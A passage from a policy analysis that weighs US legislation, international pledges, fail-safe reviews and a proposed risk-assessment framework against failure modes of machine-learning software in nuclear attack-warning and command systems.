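| Rule | Corrupted data | Hidden track | Shared fault | Untested update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Only if it affects weapons or orders | No | Arguably | Only if it affects weapons or orders |
| US-China statement | No | No | No | No |
| US, British and French pledges | No | Partly | No | No |
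| UN resolution | Identifies the risk but requires no test | Partly | No | No |
| Senate committee draft | Through testing, if it covers warning software | Same | Same | Same |
| Gillibrand bill | Yes, if the Secretary designates the software | Probably, through testing | Only if testers look for it | Partly |

The pledges are most effective against filters that hide tracks. If nobody ever reviewed the tracks a filter removed, a government would struggle to argue that a person controlled the actions "informing" its leader. But it could comply by letting operators open a list of rejected tracks, even if they were too busy to look at it.

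A fault shared by satellite and radar warnings is the hardest to cover with a rule about human control. Operators could examine both displays, the officers above them could hold a conference, and the President could decide in person, all according to the rules, and they would still be relying on the same faulty model. Only a rule about the system's design would help, such as a requirement that satellite and radar warnings pass through separately developed software.

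The Gillibrand bill deals most directly with corrupted data, listing the poisoning of training data and unauthorized changes to a model's update process among the incidents it covers. It is weaker on routine updates. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress only before first deploying a *category* of high-consequence application, so it would have to report the first missile filter but might not have to report retraining it later. The bill does require continuous monitoring after deployment, but real missile launches are so rare that monitoring could take years to reveal a higher miss rate.

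Congress could close much of the gap in section 1638 by adding the independence and accuracy of attack warnings to its list of safeguards. Someone would still have to decide what counts as independent and check whether the warnings qualify.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for periodic fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These are comprehensive, independent examinations of how well nuclear weapons and related systems resist accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The paper proposes redesigning them for AI, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

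Congress set a recent precedent in the fiscal 2022 defense act by ordering an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack warning system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it. A review with that scope could examine warning sensors and the software between them, which the public rules on weapon software don't clearly cover.

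Such a review would be best at finding shared faults. The office that buys satellite software may not know that the radar office uses a model trained on the same simulated attacks, but reviewers with access to both could find out. They could also ask how many real launches a filter had hidden and who was responsible for counting them.

Periodic reviews would be poor at catching untested updates to a machine learning model. If reviews took place every five years and developers retrained the model every month, 60 versions would enter service between reviews. Reviewers would have to examine the process for approving updates, then check whether staff had followed it for a few past versions.

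The need for secrecy is a serious objection to publishing reviews of NC3, because a detailed report on its weaknesses would help an attacker. But if everything stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were independent or whether the government fixed the problems they found. The government could partly address this by giving the full findings to a few cleared members of Congress and publishing only who led the review, when it ended and how many recommendations remain open.

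Cost is a weaker objection. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for NC3 works out to about $15 billion a year. A review costing $50 million, an invented but fairly generous figure, would be about a third of 1 percent of one year's spending. Repairs would cost more, but a government that can't afford them still benefits from knowing which parts not to trust.

### A risk assessment framework

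A review covers existing systems, while the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes standard tests to apply when the Pentagon considers adding AI. Five organizations would write the framework together: Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration, and the Pentagon's offices for policy and for nuclear deterrence. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

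The memo suggests measuring how often a model makes things up when given data close to what it would handle in service. Testers would also watch how people use the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on both the model and its operators. Uses whose failure could affect escalation would face stricter oversight than uses such as modeling how warheads age.

The tests with tired operators are a particularly good idea, because a tool that works well with rested volunteers may fail on a night shift. The staged attacks should catch some kinds of corrupted data. But the focus on made-up answers suits chatbots better than missile filters, which don't write text. For a filter, the framework would need to include measures of how often it filters out real missiles and whether it shares faults with the software for other sensors. New tests would also be needed after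 each retraining, which the memo doesn't propose.

Strategic Command would have a conflict of interest because it would help write the rules, apply them and use the tools. The Air Force requires independent analysts for its most critical weapon software, and warning models should have them too. Having five authors could also produce a weak compromise, as happened when boards ran the Cheyenne Mountain upgrade by consensus.

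The memo proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials that coordinates warheads with the missiles and aircraft that carry them. That makes sense for AI in warhead research, but the separate council that Congress created to oversee NC3 may be better suited to warning software. Neither change would help much unless someone had the power to reject a tool that failed, but the memo offers its framework only as a starting point for decisions.

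As with fail-safe reviews, much of the work would have to stay secret because realistic tests need classified data. The Pentagon could still publish the test methods and the required standard without the results. Testing would cost more than writing the framework, especially if engineers repeated it after every update, but the expense would be useful because it would give the Pentagon a reason to approve fewer tools and update them less often.

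### The Arms Control Association's recommendations

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants countries to make commitments to each other. In the July 2026 speech, he argued that nuclear-armed states should keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and should not use AI to select nuclear targets, in advance or during a war. He also said they should report regularly to a standing group of government experts on which AI tools they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks.

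Physical disconnection would help prevent an accidental launch, and there is little reason to oppose it. But any of the four failures could still mislead a leader. In a launch on false warning, a person believes the sensors and orders the launch, so no physical connection between the sensors and the weapons is needed. The ban on AI targeting has a similar limit, though it would reduce the danger that software narrows a President's options.

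Reporting to an expert group could spread good practice. A government that found a fault likely to exist elsewhere might describe it in general terms, so that others could look for it in their own systems. But governments could leave out whatever embarrassed them, and the group would have no way to tell. Participation is also doubtful, since Kimball reports that a broader series of summits on military AI lacks support from the United States, Russia and China.

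His call to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation would do the most to limit the harm from bad information, even though it isn't specifically about AI. Leaders would have time to discover a corrupted feed or a shared fault. The usual objection is that a country that waits could lose its land-based missiles in a real attack, though that matters less to countries with missiles on submarines at sea.

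### Can rivals rely on promises they can't check?

Kimball also proposes a freeze on strategic launchers, which countries could monitor largely with their own satellites and other intelligence. No country can monitor a rival's machine learning model that way. Governments are unlikely to let rivals inspect their warning computers, and even if they did, inspectors would not know what software a computer ran the next day.

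This objection is strongest when a government would gain by cheating. A country might secretly use AI to find an opponent's submarines even after promising not to. It has much less reason to cheat on a promise to test its own warning software, because a false alarm could lead it into a war it doesn't want. Rivals would also benefit from each other's tests, since a false alarm on either side endangers both.

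Perry World House is fairly optimistic about agreement for other reasons. It argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for rules made now to remain relevant for years. It also points out that much AI testing began in the private sector, so governments could refer to public standards without revealing secret programs. Both arguments favor agreements about procedures, such as a promise to test every update separately for each type of missile, because a list of approved models would soon go out of date.

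Governments could also agree to measures they can verify. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each could compare the notices with its own sensor data, so a pattern of missing notices would be obvious. A similar agreement with China, which tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, would let American warning crews check an unexpected track without relying on any machine learning model.
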